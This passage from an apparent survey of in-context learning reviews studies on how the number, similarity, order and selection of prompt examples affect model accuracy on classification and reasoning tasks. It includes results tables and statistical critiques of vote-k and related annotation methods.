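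In other studies, even one example could lower performance. *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs* (Karaca and Eravcı, 2025) collected 2,650 sentences from Turkish computer science articles and labelled each with its reason for citing another work, such as to support it or to differ from it. With no examples, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 88.4%. GPT-4o fell to 81.4% with one example, 81.6% with two and 78.8% with five. With the same numbers of examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89.1%, 86.6% and 87.9%.

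If the scores come from the researchers' 530 held-out sentences, their standard error is about 1.4 points. Gemini's changes could then be noise, but GPT-4o's loss of nearly 10 points is too large for that. This loss doesn't show that GPT-4o handles examples badly in general. The human annotators saw predictions from GPT and Gemini models before making their final decisions, which may have brought their labels closer to the labels such models give without examples. Most sentences also belonged to one class, "Background", so examples of rarer classes could lower accuracy by making the model choose those classes too often. The same sentence sometimes received different labels on different runs, and rewriting the prompt had earlier raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 52.6% to 85.0%, a much larger change than any caused by examples.

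All three curves can appear on a single dataset. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) tested five models on 200 articles from AG News, which has four topics. The scores below are macro F1 percentages, which combine precision and recall and give each topic equal weight.

| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
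| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |

The low scores may partly reflect how the models were tested. Llama 3.3 70B first appeared to do even worse because the scoring program missed labels inside longer answers, and fixing the program as much as tripled the model's score. The researchers also cut answers off after 20 tokens, so some may have ended before reaching a label. A prompt with one, two or three examples can't show all four topics, and Liu's experiments with missing labels suggest that this could mislead a model, even though the instruction here listed the topics. The missing topics might explain why Llama 3.3 70B partly recovered at five examples, but Llama 4 Scout did as badly with eight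 examples as with one.

### Why accuracy can fall

Accuracy may fall with many examples because the prompt gets too long. Baek and colleagues kept doubling the number of examples for Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, repeating examples when a dataset ran out. Repeats make the prompt longer without adding new or conflicting information, so a drop in accuracy suggests that length itself is the cause. The drop generally began once the examples took up more than a quarter of the context window, the longest prompt a model accepts. It was largest in some summarisation and reasoning tasks.

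In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random demonstrations with retrieved ones cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. Accuracy recovered when the prompts had fewer retrieved demonstrations, making them as long as the prompts with random ones. In some responses, the model answered one of the demonstrations instead of the query.

The prompt length a model can handle also depends on the task. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) tested 12 models in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*. The best did well with up to 64,000 tokens when finding similar examples was enough to answer, but many got significantly worse at 16,000 when the task required understanding all the examples together.

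However, prompt length is a poor explanation for the declines in the previous section. Sentences in PURE average about 15 words, so 160 of them are about 2,400 words, a few per cent of the 128,000 tokens that GPT-4o can read. Very small models may struggle with prompts of this size, as Tang and colleagues suggest for Llama-3.2-3B, but GPT-4o should not. The Turkish prompts were short too, with at most five example sentences.

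Irrelevant examples may also cause accuracy to fall. When a system adds examples in order of similarity, each new one is less like the query than the last. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) gives direct evidence that this kind of mismatch can do harm. Changing the example inputs substantially lowered accuracy on sentiment, logic and maths problems, even though every answer stayed correct. In Chung and colleagues' tests on Banking-77, the most similar examples consistently beat the least similar ones. But irrelevance alone can't make a curve fall, since accuracy rose when Bertsch and colleagues filled their prompts with hundreds of mostly unrelated examples. Irrelevant examples probably do more damage when the model could already do the task.

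Examples may also conflict with what a model learned in training. Tang and colleagues suspected this because PROMISE follows an old version of an international standard for software quality. When they relabelled it to match the current version, GPT-4o went from one of the weaker models to the best, with a weighted F1 of 90.5%, and every model peaked with fewer examples. This is good evidence that models need fewer examples for familiar labels. It is weaker evidence about the decline after the peak, because the decline still occurred and the relabelling also reduced the number of classes from 12 to 9. In the Turkish study, a conflict between the chosen examples and what GPT-4o had learned about the categories would fit the results, but nobody has tested this.

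*Summarize-Exemplify-Reflect* (2025) reports that accuracy on tabular data declined after 16 examples with a Mistral model and GPT-3.5-turbo. It suggests another possible cause, that the models overfit to the particular examples shown. Some declines seem specific to one model. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B was the best model on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with 4 examples and the worst with 128, regardless of how the examples were chosen.

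Finally, the format of the prompt may cause the errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports on GPT-5.4 deciding whether contract clauses contain a promise not to sue. With a standard few-shot prompt, it answered "yes" 98.7% of the time and got 83 of 154 clauses right. With the task description and no examples, it got 143 right (92.9%). Since the model could do the task without examples, the way the prompt presented them probably caused the drop. Counting how often the model gives each answer would catch this failure without any newly labeled data.

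### Three ways to use the same labels

Most of these studies vary the number of examples in the prompt without focusing on the annotation budget. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, fixed the budget at 100, 200 or 300 labelled examples and compared three ways of using them. The first put all of them in every prompt, and the second retrieved the five most similar to each query. The third, a form of automatic prompt optimisation, used half to find errors and half to choose between rewritten instructions.

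The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini on 200 items from each of six datasets. All six have fixed answers, though some also involve reasoning. Elementary Math QA has multiple-choice arithmetic problems, Navigate has true-or-false questions about directions, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and Social IQA has questions about everyday social situations. The other two cover logical fallacies and factual claims. The table gives accuracy in per cent for each use of the labels and each budget.

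| Use of the labels | Budget | Math QA | Fallacies | Navigate | BoolQ | Social IQA | Facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 0 | 54.5 | 78.0 | 66.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 80.5 | 74.5 |
| All examples shown | 100 | 62.5 | 81.5 | 69.5 | 88.5 | 78.0 | 81.5 | 76.9 |
| All examples shown | 200 | 60.5 | 85.0 | 69.5 | 88.5 | 77.0 | 86.5 | 77.8 |
| All examples shown | 300 | 58.5 | 80.0 | 71.5 | 88.0 | 78.0 | 85.5 | 76.9 |
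| Five retrieved per query | 100 | 60.5 | 79.0 | 64.0 | 89.5 | 77.0 | 84.5 | 75.8 |
| Five retrieved per query | 200 | 65.5 | 80.0 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 74.5 | 86.5 | 77.3 |
| Five retrieved per query | 300 | 66.0 | 85.5 | 66.0 | 87.5 | 78.5 | 86.5 | 78.3 |
| Optimised instruction | 100 | 51.5 | 77.5 | 69.0 | 87.5 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 74.1 |
| Optimised instruction | 200 | 56.0 | 75.0 | 66.5 | 88.5 | 78.0 | 81.5 | 74.3 |
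| Optimised instruction | 300 | 53.0 | 77.5 | 66.0 | 89.5 | 78.5 | 79.5 | 74.0 |

On average, showing all the examples beat zero-shot by 2.4 points with 100 labels and by no more than that with 300. Retrieval started lower but improved each time the pool grew, as one would expect if a larger pool contains closer matches. It also kept prompts short, with five examples instead of hundreds. The optimised instructions did no better than the original ones, although the search ran for only three rounds. On BoolQ, none of the nine ways of using labels beat the zero-shot prompt, perhaps because the passage already contains what the model needs.

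Krazius and colleagues compared the best configuration on each dataset with the second best and found no significant difference. The lowest p-value, on Navigate, was 0.219 before correction for multiple tests. But comparing the top two configurations made a significant difference very unlikely. On Elementary Math QA, for example, the top two were retrieval from 300 examples and retrieval from 200, whose scores differed by one question out of 200. A comparison with the zero-shot prompt would be more useful to someone deciding whether to label anything, but the researchers tested that prompt only on BoolQ, where it came first, half a point ahead of two other configurations.

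The best average is 3.8 points above the zero-shot average. A rough calculation from the published scores, treating them as independent, gives this difference a standard error of about 1.7. The labels therefore probably helped, though picking the best of nine averages exaggerates the gain. The differences between showing all the examples and retrieving five are too small to favour either method.

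The smallest budget was 100 labels, so the results don't show how much the first few labels improve accuracy. Five or ten fixed examples might have captured most of the gain, as one per level did for readability. The researchers also didn't try five random examples, so the results don't separate the benefit of similar examples from that of a short prompt. They tested only one set of examples at each size, so a change in accuracy from 100 to 200 could come from the particular examples as well as from their number.

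It is also unclear how far the results apply to newer models. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and GPT-5's flat scores on research ideas suggest that current reasoning models may gain less from examples on some tasks. For Elementary Math QA, the model had to give only the answer option, and the examples contained no working. Letting it write out its reasoning might have raised its score more than the 300 labelled answers did.

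## How accuracy changes with more worked solutions on reasoning tasks

A person can take several minutes to write a worked solution (a demonstration with a rationale), while telling a model to write out its reasoning takes one sentence. Rationales are therefore worth writing only if they raise accuracy above what that instruction achieves alone. Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that demonstrations with rationales led to much higher accuracy than demonstrations with only answers. Their advantage over a plain request to reason is much smaller, and it has disappeared for many recent models.

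### Worked solutions against a single sentence

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared prompts with and without worked solutions on the full test sets of GSM8K (1,319 school word problems) and MATH (5,000 competition problems). Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. For Qwen2.5 and most other recent models, accuracy with eight worked solutions was about the same as with none, or lower.

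Earlier tests had favoured worked solutions partly because of a scoring fault. Common scoring programs for GSM8K take the last number in a response as its answer and often misread responses that give the answer in a box. Worked solutions avoided the problem by showing the model how to end its response. The researchers checked this by overwriting parts of the demonstrations with "xxx". Accuracy fell as they overwrote more, but demonstrations that kept only a closing phrase such as "So the answer is" still helped. With everything overwritten, accuracy fell to the zero-shot level. When they changed the program to read the box, zero-shot prompting was more accurate than prompting with worked solutions.

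The first comparison corrected only the zero-shot score, which biased it against the worked solutions. Later comparisons used the corrected program for all scores, and the result held. Seven ways of choosing the eight demonstrations, including by similarity, variety and length of reasoning, mostly failed to beat zero-shot. When one did on GSM8K, the margin was about 0.2 points, or two or three problems. Solutions written by stronger models (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max) did better than the standard eight but only occasionally beat zero-shot.

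Weaker models still benefited. Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and the original Qwen-7B all improved significantly with worked solutions, whereas Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without them. The older findings were probably correct for the models available then.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples. For instance, replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" did not hurt Qwen2.5-72B's performance. But their error counts for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K don't fit this explanation well. The model got 183 problems wrong with no examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong both times. The examples clearly changed what the model wrote, but they introduced about as many errors as they fixed.

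Worked solutions can lower the accuracy of reasoning models. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that solutions taken from datasets did so significantly, and that even model-written ones left the most advanced model below its zero-shot score. The proposed explanation is a trade-off between guidance and distraction. An example can show the model how to proceed, but the model also has to adapt to its style, follow its format and work out how it relates to the problem. A model that already knows how to proceed is distracted without gaining any guidance. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning under altered versions of everyday rules, DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell from a perfect score to between 88% and 98% when the prompt included examples. Its score had no room to rise, but Claude 3.5 Haiku also dropped, from 89% to 67% on one set of rules.

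### Two curves in opposite directions

The examples in older datasets may be too crude for a reasoning model. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested this by using long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as examples. For each test question, they retrieved solved problems with similar wording from a bank of 114,000. They tested three Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and two models with 7 and 32 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

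Accuracy fell for every model with worked examples in the prompt. On AIME 2025, a high-school maths competition, it fell by roughly 6 to 16 points with one example and by up to 35 with three. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it fell by 1 to 5 points with one example and by 4 to 8 with three. Unfamiliar style can't be the whole reason, since two of the models had learned from traces of exactly this kind.

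Chung and colleagues found the opposite trend for reasoning models. On geometry problems from MATH, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 66.18% with 16 worked solutions to 73.07% with 128, and it generated 24% fewer reasoning tokens. The two experiments differ in nearly every respect.

| | Retrieved traces (2025) | Dataset solutions (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Supplied with the dataset |
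| Choice of examples | Most similar to each question | Not matched to the question |
| Number in the prompt | 1 to 3 | 16 to 128 |
| Test problems | AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond | MATH geometry and number theory, questions about detective novels |
| Zero-shot score for comparison | Yes | None in the tables |

Qwen3-14B's gain of 6.9 points from 16 to 128 examples doesn't show that 128 examples are better than none. If the first 16 had lowered its accuracy by ten points, it would still score below its result with no examples. Both findings could therefore be true of the same model, with accuracy dropping at the first example and partly recovering after dozens more. Neither study measured one model across the full range from zero to 128 examples.

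Accuracy also rises less steadily than it appears to from the first and last scores alone. These are the published scores, in per cent, for one model from each of two families. The detective questions come from the DetectiveQA set.

| Task | Model | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Qwen3-14B | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Geometry | GPT-5.2 | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
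| Number theory | Qwen3-14B | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Number theory | GPT-5.2 | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| DetectiveQA | Qwen3-14B | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| DetectiveQA | GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

Qwen3-14B improved on geometry only between 64 and 128 examples, and it got worse on the detective questions. GPT-5.2 did not improve on geometry. The evidence of a gain is firmer for number theory, where Qwen3-14B was tested with a fresh set of examples and five random orders of each prompt. Its average rose steadily from 86.3% to 91.2% as examples were added. Models without reasoning training did not show this gain. Qwen2.5-14B, tested the same way on geometry, scored 58.4% with 16 examples and 57.4% with 90.

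The models may not have been learning to reason from the examples. Chung and colleagues kept every question and answer but replaced all the rationales with a copy of the first one, so that 127 of 128 no longer matched their problem. Qwen3-14B's accuracy still rose from 67.0% to 70.6% between 16 and 128 examples, about half its gain with the original rationales. Qwen3-8B's rose from 57.6% to 65.8%, compared with 67.0% when the rationales were correct. Chung and colleagues take the gap between correct and copied rationales as evidence that models absorb procedures from the examples, but the gap is only one to three points.

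The rest of the gain may also come from format. The scoring required an exact match with the reference answer after some tidying, and 76% is a surprisingly low score for GPT-5.2 on high-school geometry. Some answers marked wrong may have been right but written another way, which more examples would help to prevent. Annotating 128 problems with worked solutions would take nearly 13 hours at the six minutes each assumed earlier, whereas writing only the answers would take just over two.

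The losses on AIME may be exaggerated too. The retrieved traces averaged 6,142 tokens, and the models had a limit of 32,000 tokens for prompt and response together. Three examples of average length, with their answers, take up nearly 21,000 tokens, which leaves about 11,000 for the model's own work on a difficult problem. Some of the 35-point drop could come from reasoning that hit the token limit. But the limit is a poor explanation for the loss from a single example. AIME's small size (30 problems) also can't explain why all five models declined on both tests.

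Stronger models may handle retrieved reasoning better. In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) also retrieved another model's reasoning traces. Scores on AIME 2025 and 2026 rose by 56.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, 8.6% for GPT-OSS-120B and 7.6% for GPT-5, relative to each model's starting score. Since scores cannot exceed 100%, Gemini must have started at 64% or lower. Rewriting the traces in a compact, structured form beforehand helped further. Retrieved reasoning is evidently not harmful in itself, and its effect seems to depend on both its form and the model using it.

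### Why a similar problem can mislead

On classification tasks, the best examples are usually those most similar to the test question, because similar inputs tend to share a label. Chung and colleagues tested whether this also holds for reasoning. For each test question, they ranked the training questions by similarity of meaning, then filled one prompt with the closest and another with the most distant. Averaged over five models, the closest examples did worse than both the most distant ones and an unselected set on geometry, number theory and the detective questions. This held for both reasoning models and other models.

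The proposed explanation is procedural mismatch, which means two problems look alike but need different methods. In one test question, a right triangle has legs of 60 and 80, and a perpendicular from the right angle divides the hypotenuse into two pieces. The task is to find the length of one piece. The retrieved example also involves right triangles and an unknown length, but all its triangles have a 60-degree angle, so its solution halves 24 to get 12, then 12 to get 6. Halving does not solve the test question, whose answer is 64.

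An example with the right method may not help if the model fails to adapt that method to the new problem. Wang and colleagues call this strategy transfer failure. In one AIME problem, eight people choose seats in a row of sixteen chairs so that nobody has a neighbour on both sides. The retrieved solution handled a rule against adjacent pairs by listing every forbidden pair. The same approach works for the chairs if the model lists forbidden groups of three. Instead, the model copied the example's rule and solved the problem as if no two people could sit next to each other.

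The mistake changes the answer from 2,907 possible sets of seats to 9. Eight empty chairs create nine gaps, counting the two ends. The correct rule allows up to two people in each gap, but the model's rule allows only one.

The other failure they describe is copying, where shared wording leads the model to treat two problems as the same. Their main example is less convincing than the one about chairs. The target problem concerns eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The retrieved solution, for a different puzzle about the digits 1 to 8, split them into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model's answer then stated that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions must each add up to 18.

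Wang and colleagues treat this as a misapplied step, but the statement is true. For divisibility by 11, the two sums must differ by a multiple of 11. They add up to 36, so their difference is even and at most 16, which means it must be zero. The model may have reached the statement through bad reasoning, or made a later error by not requiring the last digit to be even. Two other cases, both from chemistry, show copying more clearly. In one, the model responded to the phrase "arrange the compounds in order" by applying a rule about reaction speed to a problem on a different kind of molecule.

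The failure of similarity-based selection affects how much annotation is needed, because retrieval requires a written rationale for every example in the pool. If the closest problems work no better than a fixed set, a team can skip writing most of those rationales.

### Turning a solution into advice

A reasoning model works in two stages. It writes a trace $z$ for the question $x$, then gives an answer $y$. With a set of demonstrations $D$ in the prompt, the probability of a particular trace and answer is

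$$p(y, z \mid x, D) = p(z \mid x, D)\; p(y \mid x, z, D)$$

$D$ appears in both factors, so a misleading example can spoil the reasoning, the final answer or both. Wang and colleagues first tried removing $D$ from the second factor. The model wrote its trace with the example in the prompt, but answered from the question and trace alone. This was more accurate than ordinary one-example prompting but less accurate than using no example.

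Their fuller remedy, Insight-to-Solve, keeps the example's solution out of both stages and passes on only advice drawn from it:

1. The model compares the example question with the new one and notes what they share and where they differ, without solving either. For the chairs, it might note that both limit who sits together but that one forbids pairs and the other forbids threes.
2. It reads the example's solution alongside this comparison and extracts techniques that should carry over, such as listing the forbidden groups.
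3. It solves the new problem using the comparison and the advice. The example's solution is no longer in the prompt, so the model can't copy its steps.

An extended version then revises the trace in up to three rounds. In each round, the model proposes checks or corrections, reviews them and applies the best one. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The voting columns are for a method that uses no examples, in which the model solves each problem 3 or 32 times and the most common answer is chosen.

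| Test | Model | Zero-shot | Insight-to-Solve | With revision | Vote of 3 | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 46.7 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 51.3 | 62.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 39.3 | 44.7 |
| GPQA | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.3 | 53.3 | 55.2 | 53.1 | 55.7 |
| GPQA | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.5 | 59.6 | 63.0 | 59.5 | 60.3 |
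| GPQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 39.0 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 40.1 | 41.9 |

Insight-to-Solve beat zero-shot prompting in every row, so it does stop the example from doing harm. It is harder to tell whether the example helps, because the method also gives the model more attempts at the problem. Voting among three solutions, which takes a similar number of passes over the question, scored within 3 points of Insight-to-Solve everywhere. On AIME, the 14B model scored 56.7% and 58.0% with two methods that revise an answer without any example, compared with 54.0% for Insight-to-Solve without revision.

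The revised scores are also slightly inflated, because each is the best of three rounds, chosen by its result on the test. Qwen3-1.7B got worse on AIME after the first round. The largest reported gain was GPT-4.1's, from 34% to 48% on AIME. GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, so it may have benefited mainly from the extra writing that the steps require. A control in which the model writes its own advice without seeing a solved problem would show how much the bank of traces contributes. A model wrote all the traces in the bank, so it needs no human rationales.

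### Putting solutions in a smooth order

Worked solutions are also harder to order well than classification examples, whose order matters less as their number grows. Chung and colleagues shuffled the same solutions five times and found that the spread in accuracy increased as they added more solutions. When they repeated the test on new examples, the results were mixed. Qwen2.5-14B's standard deviation on geometry rose from 0.8 points with 16 examples to 1.6 with 90, but Qwen3-14B's on number theory was 0.9 with 16 and 0.8 with 128. Five shuffles give only a rough estimate of spread, so the increase may not be general.

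They suspected that abrupt changes of topic or method were to blame, and looked for a way to measure them. An embedding model turns each demonstration, including its rationale and answer, into a list of numbers, so that each one becomes a point in space and texts with similar content lie close together. An ordered prompt then traces a path through the points $e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n$. The turn at the $i$-th point is the angle between the step into it and the step out of it:

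$$\theta_i = \arccos\left(\frac{(e_i - e_{i-1}) \cdot (e_{i+1} - e_i)}{\lVert e_i - e_{i-1}\rVert\,\lVert e_{i+1} - e_i\rVert}\right)$$

An angle of zero means the path continues straight, and 180 degrees means it doubles back. The path's total curvature is the sum of these angles. Among random orders of 128 examples, those with lower curvature tended to have higher accuracy (correlation −0.547). This correlation comes from few orders, so it is only suggestive.

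Trying every order is impossible with 128 examples, so their method, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection, looks for a good one by a shortcut:

1. It gives every pair of demonstrations a cost. Part of the cost is the distance between them. The other part is highest when a third demonstration lies directly between the two, because going straight from one to the other would skip a step.
2. It builds a round trip through all the points by repeatedly moving to the cheapest next one, then improves the route by exchanging links.
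3. It cuts the round trip at its longest link, which leaves a path with two ends.
4. It repeats this from up to ten starting points and keeps the smoothest path.

This method takes under a minute on an ordinary processor and needs no development set. Across 24 comparisons, covering two models, three tasks and four prompt sizes, the average gain was about 1.6 points. The largest was 5.42 points, for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 examples, where accuracy rose from 75.37% to 80.79%. With a different embedding model, that gain fell to 1.46 points.

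A second experiment gives stronger evidence that smoothness matters. It compared the smooth order with a jerky order of the same examples that still kept neighbouring examples close together. The smooth order scored higher in all 16 comparisons. For GPT-5.2 on geometry, its lead shrank from 7.7 points with 16 examples to 0.6 with 128, whereas it should have grown if models became more sensitive to order as examples were added. A team that already has worked solutions loses little by sorting them this way, but will probably gain only a point or two.

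### Where solved examples still help

Most of the evidence against worked solutions comes from maths, and it doesn't apply to every kind of reasoning. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* reports scores on ProverQA, a set of logic problems, with no examples and with eight worked examples. On the hard problems, the examples raised Qwen2.5-14B from 56.5% to 74.5% and Qwen2.5-72B from 59.3% to 75.2%. Models of the same family had gained nothing from worked solutions in maths. They have probably seen far more maths solutions than formal logic in training. Logic problems also have conventions about what a solver may assume, which examples can make clear.

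Newer models gained less on these problems. Qwen3.5-27B rose from 82.0% to 87.1%, but Gemma-4-31B fell from 87.3% to 85.9% and Qwen3.5-9B from 73.3% to 71.5%. The last two changes are small enough to be noise.

Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, can need a worked example to start reasoning properly. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, Yandex's Alice AI Team (2026) compared several base models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base solved 38.1% of the problems with one worked example and close to none without it. Nemotron-3-Super's base model solved 50.4% with the example and 34.7% without it.

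Yandex's own model instead scored higher without the example (60.4%) than with it (50.5%). Its final training stage was on reasoning, so it presumably no longer needed to see how a solution should look. The two conditions used different sampling settings, which makes small differences unreliable but hardly explains a score near zero.

The length of an example also affects how much a base model writes. On a set of 500 MATH problems, longer worked examples generally raised scores. But the Alice AI Team found that examples could limit the model's reasoning to a certain length on harder problems, so it tested the model on those without examples. A short solution may be a poor example for a problem that needs pages of work.

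Examples can also correct a reasoning model when its general knowledge misleads it. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked nine reasoning models to predict 500 students' grades from facts about their lives, such as study hours, sleep and stress. In the data, study hours correlated with grades at 0.73, while most of the other facts had little connection with grades. Each prompt included 0, 8 or 16 randomly chosen examples of other students with their grades.

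With no examples, several models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours at first, but with more reasoning it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict little. Examples lowered every model's error. With 16 examples, Claude Opus 4 kept relying mostly on study hours however long it reasoned, and the length of reasoning made little difference for eight of the nine models.

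Part of the improvement may come from seeing what a typical grade is, since the error measure rises when predictions are all too high or too low. But that wouldn't explain why the predictions followed study hours more closely. The models' written reasoning suggests that they looked for the students most like the one in question and started from those grades. This works because similar students tend to get similar grades, just as similar bank queries tend to share a label. The examples contain no rationales, so a school could take all 16 from its existing records.

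## Choosing which examples to annotate

Many teams have only unlabelled inputs, such as a year of customer messages, and can label perhaps a hundred of them. Selective annotation means choosing that hundred deliberately instead of at random. It grew out of active learning, in which researchers train a model on a few labels, use it to find the examples most worth labelling next, and retrain it. In-context learning needs no training, so performance depends on which labelled examples are available when a query arrives.

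### How vote-k picks examples

Su and colleagues split the work into two steps. Before any queries arrive, an algorithm picks $M$ examples from a large unlabelled collection, and people label them. Then, for each query, a program retrieves the most similar labelled examples and puts as many as will fit into the prompt. Only the first step requires annotation, so people label $M$ examples in total unless the team also needs a development set.

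Their algorithm, vote-k, favours examples that resemble many others, but not the same others as the examples already picked. Using an embedding model, the program links each example to its $k$ nearest neighbours. Every unchosen example $v$ then votes for the examples it links to. The score of an example $u$ is the sum of its votes:

$$\text{score}(u) = \sum_{v \,\text{unchosen},\; v \to u} s(v), \qquad s(v) = \rho^{-c(v)}$$

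Here $c(v)$ is the number of $v$'s own neighbours that the program has already chosen. With $\rho = 10$, a vote from $v$ is worth 1 if none of $v$'s neighbours has been chosen, 0.1 if one has, and 0.01 if two have. Su and colleagues used $\rho = 10$ and $k = 150$, in collections of 3,000 examples.

Suppose a bank receives six messages and $k = 2$. Messages A, B and C are about lost cards, and D, E and F are about transfers.

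| Message | Links to | Score at the start | Score after choosing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 2 | 0.1 |
| B | A, C | 2 | 0.1 |
| C | A, B | 3 | – |
| D | C, E | 2 | 2 |
| E | D, F | 2 | 1.1 |
| F | D, E | 1 | 1 |

C is chosen first, with votes from A, B and D. A and D started with equal votes, but once C is chosen, A loses C's vote and gets only a tenth of a vote from B, because B's neighbour C is already in the chosen set. D keeps its full votes from E and F, so it is chosen next, and the two labelled examples cover both topics.

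Voting selects only the first tenth of the annotation budget. People label those examples, and the language model uses them as demonstrations to answer all the unlabelled ones. The program measures the model's confidence in each answer by its average log-probability, sorts the examples by confidence and divides them into $M$ equal groups. It drops the most confident tenth of the groups and picks the example with the most votes from each remaining group. For a budget of 100, 10 examples come from the first vote and 90 from the groups. A variant, fast vote-k, skips the confidence step and runs more than ten times faster. It scored only 1.1 to 1.2 points lower on three test datasets.

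### The gains of 2022

Su and colleagues tested vote-k on ten datasets, using GPT-J for seven and Codex-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained further on code, for three. Vote-k beat random selection by an average of 5.2 points with 100 annotated examples and 5.8 with 18. On six of the ten datasets, 18 examples chosen by vote-k beat 100 random ones. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a scene, vote-k's advantage was 7.5 points for a small GPT-Neo model but only 2.6 for the larger GPT-3.

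With 100 labels, the gain depended on retrieving similar examples. When the program drew demonstrations from the pool at random, vote-k went from leading by 5.5 points on HellaSwag to trailing by 0.7. On MWoZ, which involves tracking what a customer has asked for in a conversation, a lead of 4.2 points became a deficit of 8.2. This makes sense because an example with many votes is a near neighbour of many others, so retrieval will select it for many queries, provided that the queries resemble the unlabelled collection. Drawing demonstrations at random loses that advantage and can pair unusual examples from the varied pool with unrelated queries.

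The 18-label gain came without retrieval, because all 18 examples fitted into every prompt. Perhaps a small, varied set conveys the range of a task when every prompt includes the whole set, whereas a random dozen from a pool of 100 does not. There is less reason to expect a benefit for worked solutions to maths problems, since similar problems often mislead recent models.

### The same test two years later

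In *Effective Demonstration Annotation for In-Context Learning via Language Model-Based Determinantal Point Process*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reran vote-k on GPT-J with 100 labels. Six of their datasets also appear in the 2022 paper, so the two papers' accuracy figures, in per cent, can be compared.

| Dataset | Random, 2022 | Vote-k, 2022 | Random, 2024 | Vote-k, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
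| MRPC | 63.5 | 70.7 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| SST-5 | 44.2 | 53.0 | 47.4 | 47.9 |
| MNLI | 37.4 | 47.3 | 39.4 | 40.3 |
| DBpedia | 89.8 | 93.4 | 90.3 | 86.9 |
| RTE | 51.5 | 55.5 | 47.6 | 49.1 |
| HellaSwag | 65.2 | 70.7 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| Average | 58.6 | 65.1 | 59.4 | 58.9 |

The two papers report similar results for random choice but not for vote-k, which had an average gain of 6.5 points in Su and colleagues' tests and a loss of half a point in Wang and colleagues'. Differences in prompts or in the unlabelled collections might explain some of this. Wang and colleagues were introducing a competing method and had little reason to get the best out of vote-k, though Su and colleagues had the opposite incentive. GPT-J is barely better than guessing on MNLI and RTE, so those rows are weak evidence either way. Still, vote-k's benefit disappeared on the same model with the same budget, so it can't be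 relied on for a fivefold saving. Fast vote-k did better in the 2024 tests, beating random choice by 1.6 points across all nine language-understanding tasks.

### Hard examples or familiar ones

Vote-k takes examples from nearly the whole range of the model's confidence. Two later methods use the model's uncertainty more selectively, and they favor different examples.

Mavromatis, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Which Examples to Annotate for In-Context Learning?*, argue that labelling something the model can already answer wastes part of the budget. Their method, AdaICL, works as follows:

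1. The model answers every unlabelled example, and the program marks the least confident half as hard.
2. The program links neighbours much as vote-k does. Each hard example "covers" the hard examples that link to it, directly or through one other.
3. It repeatedly picks the example that covers the most hard examples not yet covered.
4. If labels remain in the budget once everything is covered, the model answers again with the new demonstrations, and the program draws up a fresh list of hard examples.

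Picking only the least confident examples would risk spending the budget on oddities. The coverage step prevents this, because an oddity has few neighbours.

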